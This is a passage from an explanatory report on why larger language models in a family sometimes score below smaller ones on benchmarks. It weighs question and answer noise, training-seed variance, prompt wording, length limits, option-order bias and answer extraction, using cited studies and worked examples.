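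Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *STEM*, describe these scores as a clear violation of the expected trend. They suggest that the models may have memorised some of the test material, so the scores don't reflect real ability. But chance in the questions could account for both drops, which are 4.5 and 2.0 points, while the unpaired standard error of a difference is about 5 points. Two equally good models would differ by nine or more questions, in either direction, about 36% of the time. Even with the smaller standard error from Wang's rule, 3.5 points, the drops are only 1.3 and 0.6 standard errors, well short of 1.96.

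The second drop also depends on how one measures size, since the 32B model has more active parameters than the 235B model. Among the six dense models, the largest scores best and the only reversal is at 14B.

Scores for the previous generation, Qwen2.5, drop at almost the same sizes, from 36.36 to 32.83 between 7B and 14B and from 47.97 to 45.88 between 32B and 72B. This repetition is some evidence against chance. However, both generations took the same test, so if its few questions happen to suit the 7B and 8B models, the same chance effect would appear in both.

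SuperGPQA is a better check because it uses different questions and many more of them. Scores on it rise with every increase in size for both Qwen3 and the dense Qwen2.5 models. The smallest step for Qwen3 is 1.45 points, between the 14B and 30B models. On a test of 10,000 questions, the unpaired standard error of a difference at that accuracy would be under 0.7 points, so even this step is more than two standard errors. If the 14B model really knew less science than the 8B, we would expect some sign of it in the SuperGPQA scores.

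The instruction-tuned versions don't show the same drops either. The Qwen Team tested them on GPQA Diamond with ten answers per question. In thinking mode, scores rose with each increase in size, from 27.9% to 71.1%. With thinking mode off, the 14B model scored far above the 8B (54.8% against 39.3%) and the 235B scored above the 32B, but the 8B scored 2.4 points below the 4B. These models had further training, so their results can't establish what happened in the base models. Still, the drops occur between different pairs of sizes, which looks more like noise than a problem with learning at a particular size.

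By the same arithmetic, chance probably doesn't explain every reversal in the report. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, the 14B base model scored 62.02% and the 30B model 59.04%. The unpaired standard error of that difference is about one point, so the gap is about three standard errors and is unlikely to come from luck in which questions were chosen. A more obvious cause is that the 30B model has few active parameters.

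### Chance in the answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. It may therefore answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. The decoding seed fixes these random choices, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours more likely tokens.

When each model answers each question once, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) already includes this kind of chance. Separating the two kinds is still useful because averaging repeated answers reduces only the variation in the answers. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model never gets right to ones it always does. Two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error) then comes from the answers and one third from the questions. Averaging two answers per question cuts the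 variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model, Wang found that chance in the questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of a difference as chance in the answers. Running such a test several times and averaging the results would therefore remove much of the noise in a single run. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems and is about as small as GPQA Diamond, two typical models need to be 11 points apart for an unpaired comparison of single answers to reach p < 0.05. A paired comparison that averages over several answers can reach it with a difference of 2 to 4 points.

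Many testers set the temperature to zero instead, so that the model always takes its most probable token. This makes repeated runs agree more closely, but it doesn't make the score a more precise measure of ability. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found the same total noise at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, though most of it came from variation in the model's answers at 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2.

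Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 33% and 100%, so it scores 67% on average. At temperature zero, it always picks the answer to which it gives the higher probability, which raises its score to 75% without any change to the model.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a graphics processor, the order depends partly on which other prompts it is handling at the same time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved.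 The shifts were similar in all four models.

This matters most when two answers are almost tied. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.43 and a wrong one 0.44, a small shift is enough to change which one it picks. When a model writes out its reasoning, there are many more near-ties, and a different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. Fu and colleagues therefore expect models that give shorter answers to be less affected.

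They studied probabilities, not test scores. The best guide for scores is the BLINK reruns in *On the Limits of Scale*, where changing the hardware moved the smaller model's net lead by up to 11 questions.

### Chance in the training run

Training is also partly random, because the developer starts from random parameter values and shuffles the training data. A different random seed gives a somewhat different model. Measuring the size of that difference requires several complete training runs that differ only in their seed, which is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from fairly small models.

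Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7B models that differed only in their starting values. The table compares the standard deviation between those runs with the standard error due to the limited number of questions, which is calculated from the 95% intervals they report. Both are in percentage points and averaged over checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

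| Test | What it asks for | Questions | Spread between training runs | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia facts | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Natural Questions | Short factual answers | 3,610 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| MMLU, completion form | Exam knowledge in many subjects | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| ARC Challenge | School science | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of a passage | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
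| COPA | Causes and effects | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that the spread between training runs is generally well below the 95% interval. That comparison makes the spread look small because the interval extends almost two standard errors each way. Compared with a single standard error, the spread from changing the training seed is about as large as the uncertainty from the choice of questions on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the two tests that depend most directly on remembering facts.

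The two columns overlap, so adding them would count some of the chance variation twice. Two training runs can produce models that know the same amount but get different questions right, and the standard error already includes that variation. Wang tested whether runs differ by more than this by comparing pairs of models that differed only in training seed. If the two models in each pair were equally good, about 5% of the pairs should differ at p < 0.05. The share was lower than that on HellaSwag but higher on Natural Questions, so some runs apparently do learn more facts than others with the same recipe.

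Smaller models can vary more. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1B models on 25 collections of text, with three seeds for each. For some collections, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 points on most tests. The 2-point figure was the top of the range, and three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also found large differences in accuracy among 1.3B models trained with eight seeds, even when the order of the data stayed fixed and only the starting values changed.

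Average scores over many tests vary much less between training runs than scores on single tests. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a 1.6B model's training on three separate sets of data. The average over ten tests stayed between 55.5% and 55.7%, but the score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3B models trained with different seeds had average scores within 0.5 points of one another, but their scores on a grammar test were 1.6 points apart. A model family can therefore have smooth overall results and still show chance highs and lows in individual subjects.

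Occasionally a whole training run goes wrong. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten models at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent within a size, and larger models did better on every test that wasn't too hard for all of them. Two of the fifty models were outliers, and both were of the largest size and had a sudden jump in loss during training. If the developers had trained only one model at each size, and the 410M model had been one of those two, the problem could have looked like an effect of size.

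Individual answers varied far more than total scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs of the same size with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, κ was only about 0.5.

That finding weakens another part of Hu and colleagues' argument. They treat an irregular pattern of answers to a question across the Qwen3 sizes, such as right at 4B, wrong at 8B and right again at 14B, as a sign that some models had memorised the answer. If two runs of the same size disagree on many questions, irregular patterns will also be common across sizes, even without memorisation.

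Fine-tuning, the further training of a base model, adds more randomness. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model repeatedly with different seeds and tested each version on the same 1,000 questions at temperature zero. The variation between runs was about twice the usual error margin of ±3.4 points for a test of that length, and far more than Madaan and colleagues found for base models. This result comes from one project in an unusual setting, so it may not be typical, but it suggests that the small spreads in the table may not apply to the instruction-tuned models most people use.

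### Why one run per size isn't enough

A released family normally contains one model of each size, each from a single training run. A model's scores therefore reflect both its size and the luck of that run, and no test of the released models can separate the two. Asking more questions or collecting repeated answers measures the released models more precisely, but it can't show how another model of the same size, trained the same way, would have scored.

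Suppose a 14B model scores 1.5 points below an 8B model from the same family on a test so long that the standard error is negligible. The difference between those two models is real and matters to someone choosing between them. But if the standard deviation between training runs is 0.6 points, as on Natural Questions, two runs of the *same* size typically differ by about 0.85 points, so a gap of 1.5 points would be unusual but would sometimes occur. If the standard deviation is 2 points, as in the noisiest cases Magnusson and colleagues found, two runs typically differ by 2.8 points, and a gap of 1.5 points would be ordinary.

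Much larger gaps are harder to attribute to the training seed. The 44-point gap between Gemma 3 12B and 27B on ScienceQA's particle questions is many times the spread in any of these studies, though the studies measured whole tests, and scores on a single narrow topic may vary more. A training run can also fail outright, as the two PolyPythias outliers show, but a developer would probably notice a serious failure before release.

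The direct solution is to train every size several times, as van der Wal and colleagues did, but we can't learn much about specialist knowledge from models as small as theirs. Even the 410M models scored no better than chance on ARC Challenge. Madaan and colleagues' 7B models are large enough to answer factual questions, but they are all the same size.

Comparing a model's last few checkpoints can partly substitute for training it several times, and takes less compute. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained twenty 1B models, ten with different starting values and ten with the data in a different order. The tests on which scores varied most between these models were generally also the ones on which a single model's score varied most between its last few checkpoints (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order). On ARC Challenge, a 1B model's score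 ranged over 1.7 points across its final 30 checkpoints.

Where a developer has published late checkpoints, as with Pythia and OLMo 2, an evaluator can check whether a reversal is larger than the score's normal fluctuation near the end of training. If the larger model trails at some of its last checkpoints and leads at others, the final scores are weak evidence of a decline. A consistent gap is better evidence, but it still describes only one run, and bad luck early in training would affect all the late checkpoints.

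## Can the prompt or the way a model is run cause the drop?

The prompt or the way a model is run can cause the drop only if it affects models of different sizes differently. A confusing prompt that lowers every model's score by ten points leaves their order unchanged. Suppose the veterinary college repeats its exam with three worked examples before each question, and its middle and largest models get these results (the numbers are invented).

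| Model | No examples (%) | Three worked examples (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle model | 63 | 65 | +2 |
| Largest model | 56 | 68 | +12 |
| Largest model's lead | −7 | +3 | +10 |

The examples help both models, but they help the largest one by ten points more, which turns a seven-point deficit into a three-point lead. A new prompt changes the gap by the difference between the two models' changes in score, so showing that the largest model does better with it is not enough. The smaller model has to be tested with the same prompt.

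This kind of flip happens within real model families. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) wrote the same questions about high-resolution images in 48 formats, which differed only in how they labelled and separated the answer options. Qwen2.5-VL 32B beat the 7B model in 41 formats and lost in seven, so a tester who used only one of those seven would have reported a reversal. The 7B model's score ranged from 72.7% to 81.7% across the formats, and the 32B model's from 78.9% to 81.5%.

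Gemma 3 27B's scores varied more across the 48 formats than Gemma 3 4B's (a range of 5.9 points against 3.9), but the 27B model scored higher in every format because it was about 11 points ahead on average. A difference in sensitivity to format can change which model scores higher only when the gap between them is small enough.

### The brevity study

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) argues that larger models sometimes score lower than smaller ones because they write too much. The study covers 31 models, from 0.5B to 405B parameters, and 1,485 problems from five tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), BoolQ (reading comprehension), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), ARC-Easy (easy school science) and MMLU-STEM (exam questions in science and mathematics).

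For each problem, Hakim compared the average accuracy of models of up to 10B parameters with that of models of 70B or more. The large models led by more than five points on 715 problems, and the small models did so on 115 (7.7%). On those 115, the small models led by 28.4 points on average.

Hakim then reran the 115 problems with three small models and four large ones, using three prompts. The original prompt was little more than the question followed by "Answer:" or "Solution:". The brief prompt limited the length of the response, for example to 50 words for a mathematics problem or to a letter and one sentence for a multiple-choice question. The third prompt limited it to the answer alone.

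| Prompt | Small models (%) | Large models (%) | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 40.2 | 44.2 |
| Brief | 81.3 | 66.5 | 14.8 |
| Answer only | 69.5 | 61.7 | 7.8 |

With the brief prompt, the large models' median answer fell from 197 tokens to 78, and the small models' lead shrank by two thirds. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the large models moved ahead by 7.7 and 15.9 points. Hakim concludes that large models can solve these problems but introduce errors by writing too much, perhaps because the people who rate answers during training reward thoroughness.

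The gap alone can be misleading. The answer-only prompt produced the smallest gap because the small models lost about 15 points, even though the large models also did worse with it than with the brief prompt.

A more serious difficulty is that Hakim chose the 115 problems because larger models had failed them. Whether a model gets a particular question right depends partly on incidental details of wording. A new prompt will turn some right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones, and over a whole test these changes largely cancel out. But on questions chosen because a model failed them, most of its answers start out wrong, so almost any new prompt will raise its score, an effect called regression to the mean. The small models had done well on the same questions, so their scores will tend to fall for the same reason.

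With the new prompt, the large models' scores rose by 26.3 points and the small models' fell by 3.1, which Hakim takes as evidence that long answers caused the errors. Selection and a clearer prompt could together produce much the same pattern, even if length had no effect. For example, if selection raised the large models' scores by 15 points and lowered the small models' by 15, and the clearer prompt raised every model's score by 12, the large models would gain 27 points and the small ones would lose 3.

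The brief prompt was probably clearer. On multiple-choice questions it asked for a letter and the original prompt didn't, although the scoring rule marked an answer wrong if it found no clear letter. On the ARC-Easy problems, the small models led by 71.4 points under the original prompt, so the large models can't have scored above 28.6% on questions meant to be easy. Failing to name a letter is at least as plausible a reason for such low scores as excessive reasoning.

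*On the Limits of Scale* found that the smaller models' selected leads also shrank when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of asking for brevity. If such leads shrink whether models write more or less, selection is probably part of the reason they shrank in both studies.

A neutral rewording of the same 115 problems would help separate the two explanations. It would require a letter or a number, as the brief prompt does, but set no limit on length. If the large models gained 20 points from that, brevity could account for only about six of the 26. Another useful check would be to select problems using one set of models and test the prompts on a different set, whose failures played no part in the selection. Hakim reports neither test. The study's main significance test compares the large models' scores under the original and brief prompts, which shows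 that they improved but not why. The study also doesn't show how brevity affects scores on the other 1,370 problems, where it might reduce the large models' lead.

The two cases in which the large models moved ahead are based on very few problems. MMLU-STEM contributed at most 11, so each problem counts for at least nine points and the 15.9-point lead amounts to fewer than two problems. GSM8K contributed 13, so its 7.7-point lead amounts to one problem.

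The four "large" models in the rerun also include two that fall below the study's own 70B threshold, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek 67B. Hakim says the selection favoured large models more prone to overthinking, and calls the two-thirds reduction an upper bound.

The original count included eleven models of 70B or more according to the text, but the list of models contains only four, all from Llama. One changed answer moves the group's average on a problem by 25 points if the group has four models, and by nine if it has eleven. Both changes exceed the five-point threshold, so chance may account for many of the 115 problems. The groups also mix model families, so the count is weak evidence about the effect of size within any one family.

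The study shows that changing the prompt can greatly improve large models' scores on questions they had failed, but it doesn't establish that long answers caused those failures.

### Are larger models less sensitive to the prompt?

The evidence is mixed on whether sensitivity to prompt wording falls steadily as models get larger. If it did, a poorly chosen prompt would usually hurt the smaller model more, and prompting would be unlikely to make a larger model score lower than a smaller one.

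In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models of 1B to 7.6B parameters on 500 questions from each of five tests. They asked every question in five ways, including a paraphrase, a version with the instruction moved, and one with three worked examples. They measured sensitivity to the prompt as the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. They left out the chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, because their scoring rule misread many of the replies to it.

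The correlation between model size and this gap ranged from −0.244 on news topics to 0.474 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and none of the five correlations was statistically significant. But with only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the audit could easily have missed a moderate trend. It also covers a narrow range of sizes, and its models come from seven families.

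Comparisons within a model family are more useful here. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning, using changes such as typos, extra characters around the prompt, added context and paraphrases. It measured how far the worst change of each type lowered a model's score. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) told models to answer as various people, such as a biologist or a religious person. It measured how much accuracy typically differed between two of 48 settings, which varied the wording of the persona, the wording of the question and the temperature.

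The table lists these results alongside those of Karmakar and Chatterjee and of Rosenthal and colleagues. The measures differ, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Source | Family and sizes | Sensitivity, smallest to largest (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, 8B, 32B | 4.6, 6.6, 3.6 |
| Romanou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 11.5, 5.7 |
| Guerra-Solano and Li | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 7B, 14B | 6.6, 1.0, 1.6 |
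| Rosenthal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 32B | 9.1, 2.7 |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, 27B | 3.9, 5.9 |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee, ARC Challenge | Gemma 3 1B, 4B | 17.6, 37.0 |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee, ARC Challenge | Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | 9.8, 9.8 |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee, ARC Challenge | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B | 5.4, 4.8 |

Larger models are often less sensitive to changes in the prompt, but there are several exceptions. Of the three Qwen3 models tested, the 8B was the most sensitive, almost entirely because of extra characters such as spaces and quotation marks. At worst, these lowered its score by 16.5 points, compared with 7.2 for the 4B and 5.4 for the 32B. A stray character in a test's template could therefore erase an 8B model's lead over a 4B one. Typos lowered scores at every size, though slightly less for larger models. Paraphrases lowered the three Qwen3 scores by about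 a point or less, so ordinary differences in wording would seldom change the models' ranking.

Other evidence on prompt sensitivity is mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity fell systematically with size within each model series on MMLU, a broad exam test. It also found that a single worked example reduced sensitivity substantially, and that MoE models tended to be more sensitive than dense models of the same family. The MoE result matters because the largest model in a family is often an MoE model.

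By contrast, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Cao and colleagues that scores varied slightly more across prompts for the 70B version of Llama 2 Chat than for the 7B version. The 70B model's scores on its best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Among models that also handle images, *Promptception* (2025) found that a 1B model was highly sensitive to the prompt, while 8B and 38B models were about as sensitive as each other. The very smallest models may well be the most sensitive, but among larger models size is a poor guide to sensitivity.

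*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five models of 2B to 7B parameters on 200 medical questions from each of three tests, asking each question in five styles. It measured consistency as the share of the five styles that produced a model's most common answer. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, was the most consistent on every test, with averages of 0.85 to 0.89. But on 77 of the 200 questions from MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam, it chose the same wrong answer all five times.

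Each of the five models comes from a different family, so the study can't isolate the effect of size, but it does show that a prompt can change which of two models scores higher. When the MedQA prompt contained only the question and options, Mistral 7B scored 50.5% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 43.5%. When the prompt told the models to answer as a practising physician, Mistral scored 34.0% and Llama 47.0%. On 200 questions, Mistral's seven-point lead under the first prompt could be chance, but the 20-point swing between prompts is hard to explain by chance.

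Hariprasad concludes that the physician prompt consistently lowers accuracy, but Llama's results don't support this. With that prompt, Llama came close to its best score on MedQA and scored at least as high on PubMedQA as with any other style. Mistral's accuracy did fall, perhaps partly because the models' replies were limited to ten tokens. Across all five prompt styles, 4.7% of Mistral's MedQA replies contained no usable answer. If most of those came from the physician prompt, they would account for much of the drop.

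### When the sizes are run differently

The prompt and settings can also differ between sizes, often because testers add the largest model later or run it on another system. *HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a clear case. It tests whether AI systems can work out a user's habits from hundreds of past conversations and apply them to a new request by choosing one of four actions. Its scores for five Qwen3 sizes form a peak much like those on specialised knowledge tests, though it doesn't measure such knowledge itself.

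The researchers tested each model size with eight methods of storing and retrieving past conversations. With five of the eight, a size between the smallest and the largest scored best. With SeCom, for example, accuracy rose from 29.6% at 4B to 32.2% at 32B, then fell to 31.1% at 235B.

The evaluation protocol changed between the 32B and 235B models. The models from 4B to 32B ran with thinking mode off and a shorter prompt, and the scoring program accepted answers in several forms. The 235B model ran with thinking mode on and an extra instruction at the end of the prompt, and its reply had to follow one exact format. Zhang and colleagues say the comparison is therefore not a controlled test of size. The changes could have helped or hurt the 235B model, so its true position relative to the 32B model is unknown.

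The change of protocol can't explain every drop. With a method called LightMem, accuracy fell from 28.1% at 14B to 25.0% at 32B, even though both models ran the same way. That is the largest of the 32 steps between neighbouring sizes, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

Even one setting can change which model scores higher, as thinking mode did for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B and 8B models on GPQA Diamond. A table that mixed scores from thinking and non-thinking modes could show either model ahead.

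### Longer reasoning and length limits

Larger models may also lose marks if they reason for longer, since *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* shows that extra reasoning can lower accuracy. The researchers inserted irrelevant mathematical statements into trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of them right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% when it reasoned at length. The researchers also let models choose how long to reason and ranked five answers to each question by length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest.

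That second result doesn't prove that longer reasoning caused the errors, because a model that has already made a mistake may write more. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1's accuracy didn't decline with longer reasoning, though Claude Opus 4's did. They also designed the tasks to bring out the problem. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests and declined very little on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks.

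Longer reasoning seems to make little difference to accuracy on factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 models factual questions without access to outside sources and varied how long the models reasoned. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. The researchers point out that reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Turning thinking mode on can still help, but reasoning for longer after that adds little.

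Longer reasoning often produced more wrong answers, because models attempted questions they would otherwise have declined. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined. This wouldn't lower a score that counts only correct answers. But on a test that deducts marks for errors, a larger model that reasons for longer could score lower than a smaller one that declines more often.

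A token limit too low for the model to finish reasoning is a more likely cause of a drop on an ordinary knowledge test. Zhao and colleagues found that two Gemini 2.5 models often couldn't finish reasoning within 256 tokens. Raising the limit to 1,024 improved their accuracy on SimpleQA by more than six points, but raising it to 2,048 didn't help further.

The same length limit can affect models of different sizes unequally. On Hakim's 115 problems, large models wrote 202 tokens on average and small ones 127. Suppose the veterinary college's limit cuts off the largest model on 24 of the 200 questions and the middle model on four, and that each would have answered about 60% of these correctly with a higher limit. Raising the limit would then give the largest model about 14 more correct answers and the middle model about two, reducing the middle model's lead from 14 questions to two.

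## Can the answer format or the scoring cause the drop?

A model's output can favour the right answer and still be marked wrong, because the tester has to turn that output into a single choice before marking it. If this step fails more often for the largest model in a family than for a middle-sized one with the same knowledge, the largest will score lower.

### Three ways to take an answer

In letter scoring, the tester shows the model the question and the lettered options, followed by the word "Answer:". The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the answer, so the model never writes a reply.

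In text scoring, often called cloze evaluation, the prompt contains the question without the options. The tester appends each option to the prompt, calculates the probability the model assigns to the option's text, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Many testers therefore use the average log-probability per token, which can change which option is selected.

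In extraction, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for the answer. The program may look first for a phrase such as "The answer is C", then for a letter standing alone if it finds no such phrase.

Suppose the veterinary college asks which painkiller is poisonous to cats even in small doses. The options are (A) buprenorphine, (B) gabapentin, (C) paracetamol and (D) robenacoxib, and the correct answer is C. The outputs below are invented examples of what one model might produce.

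| Method | The model's output | Answer taken | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | A 0.38, B 0.05, C 0.34, D 0.03 | A | Wrong |
| Text scoring | "Paracetamol" 0.11, every other name below 0.02 | C | Right |
| Extraction of the last letter standing alone | "Paracetamol. A cat can't break it down properly." | A | Wrong |

The model ranks paracetamol highest when the options have no letters, but under letter scoring a slight bias towards A makes it lose the mark. A human marker would accept its written reply as correct, but the program reads the "A" in "A cat" as the chosen option.

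### The order of the options

A leaning towards one letter is a form of option-order bias, in which a model's choice changes when the same options are reordered. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) measured this bias in 41 models on 12 tests. It asked each question several times, rotating the options so that each one appeared once at every letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes.

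One of the questions asks what type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8B model, chose A in all four orderings of the answer options. It was right only in the original order, where "heat" was option A, so a tester who used that order alone would have credited it with knowing the answer.

In tests with at least three options, when every correct answer was placed at the same letter, a model's accuracy differed by 16.7 points on average between the best and worst letter. Changing the order of the options also changed which of two models scored higher in 15.4% of pairs. Those pairs include models from different families, so the figure doesn't show how often the order changes which of two sizes in the same family scores higher.

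Option order probably costs small models more than large ones in most cases. Ok and colleagues found that flip rates fall closely with accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.95), and larger models are usually more accurate. Part of this is arithmetic. With K options, every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer among its K answers, so

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is 95% accurate on four-option questions can flip its answer on at most 20% of them. But flips concentrate on questions where the model's top two options are nearly tied, so a large model may flip as often as a small one on a subject that is hard for it.

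*Bits or permutations?* (2026) compares two small models, of 0.6B and 1.7B parameters, after compressing each weight to four bits. On the questions where the leading options were closest, the smaller model gave different answers in 79% of pairs of option orders and the larger one in 59%. Where one option was furthest ahead, the figures were 51% and 17%. Before compression, the 0.6B model's answers to this second group of questions never changed with the order. If a tester compresses only the largest model in a family to fit it into memory, compression could cause errors that look like an effect of size. However, compression may harm models this small more than it harms large ones.

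Reordering the answer options can greatly change a smaller model's lead over a larger one in the same family without eliminating it. On a picture puzzle in *On the Limits of Scale*, Qwen3-VL 4B answered 30 more of the 150 questions correctly than the 32B model. Reversing the order of the options cut that lead to nine, because the 32B model's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 70.0% and the 4B model's fell from 80.7% to 76.0%. A change this large could easily have erased a smaller lead.

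The simplest protection against a model favouring certain letters is an answer key that uses each letter equally often. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoided option D on a test of teaching knowledge. The test's answer key was roughly balanced, and scores from a single run were very close to the average over four runs that placed the correct answer at each position in turn.

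A balanced answer key doesn't make individual answers stable. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a Llama model's answers flipped on about 54% of questions, whether its accuracy varied noticeably with the position of the correct option or hardly at all. Ok and colleagues found that correcting for a model's bias towards certain letters left the share of pairs that changed order at 15.4%, while combining each order with its reverse lowered it to 10.6%. But stable answers don't prove that a model knows the material. Combining the orders raised accuracy by 2.8 points, and it also raised the share of questions on which a model consistently gave the same wrong answer by 6.2 points.

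### Practice at multiple choice

A model may also lose marks because its training included few exam-style questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines what happens when developers use their knowledge of a kind of test during training, for example by adding question-and-answer data. This differs from leaking the test, because the training data need not include the actual questions.

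They tested 56 base models, from 70M to 70B parameters, and fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computation used in training, r is the chance level, and c is the point where scores start to rise above chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The table gives θ in percentage points.

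| Test | Lettered options | Text scoring | Lettered options, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 12.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Testers normally use text scoring for ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, and newer and older models scored about the same that way. When the same questions had lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and the lead almost vanished. They conclude that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, not necessarily because they know more.

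These comparisons are between generations of models, so they don't show that the ranking of two sizes in one family can reverse. Sizes of the same generation usually have similar training data. Older models began to beat chance on MMLU only at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B before any fine-tuning, but at about the scale of Pythia 410M after fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions. Small models can evidently hold knowledge that they don't show when choosing between lettered options, so this format will usually favour the larger sizes.

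Lettered options could still produce a drop if a developer trained a middle-sized model on more exam-style questions than the largest one, perhaps through distillation. The easiest check is to rescore the same questions with text scoring. If the larger model then scores higher, missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the drop. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that text scoring gives smoother trends with scale. However, it can't handle an option such as "all of the above", which makes sense only beside the others.

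### Replies that the program can't read

Extraction fails when a reply gives an answer in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 437 clinical expressions in Portuguese, each with a list of search results. The models had to choose the matching code from a classification used in primary care and write it between two tags.

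Llama-3.2-1B followed this format in only 1.5% of its replies, while every model above 4B parameters followed it in at least 93.9%. For a query about stroke, the 1B model found a correct code but wrote it inside the opening tag instead of between the tags. Its near-zero score therefore understates what it could do. Failures like this exaggerate the advantage of larger models, so they are more likely to hide a reversal than to create one.

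A limit on answer length can make larger models score lower than smaller ones. *Empowering Large Language Models in Wireless Communication* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about wireless technology and marked a reply wrong if no answer appeared within 30 tokens. Llama 2 7B scored 12.4% and the 13B model 15.5%, while TinyLlama, a separate 1.1B model with a similar design, scored 37.8%. Blind guessing would score at least 25%, so the two larger models' scores can't be a fair measure of what they know about wireless technology.

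The researchers attribute the low scores to the Llama 2 models' trouble following instructions about length and format. A model that begins with a sentence of explanation could easily use up 30 tokens before it gives a letter. But long replies may not be the only cause. If they were, asking for step-by-step reasoning should have lowered the two scores, but it raised them to 23.7% and 25.4% under the same limit.

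Testers also differ in how they handle unreadable replies. Lin, Zhang and colleagues counted them as errors. When Ok and colleagues tested step-by-step answers, they dropped any question that had no readable answer in one of its orders, which could raise the score of a model whose unreadable replies come mostly on hard questions. *On the Limits of Scale* used GPT-5.4 to decide unclear replies, which made up only 0.4% of the total.

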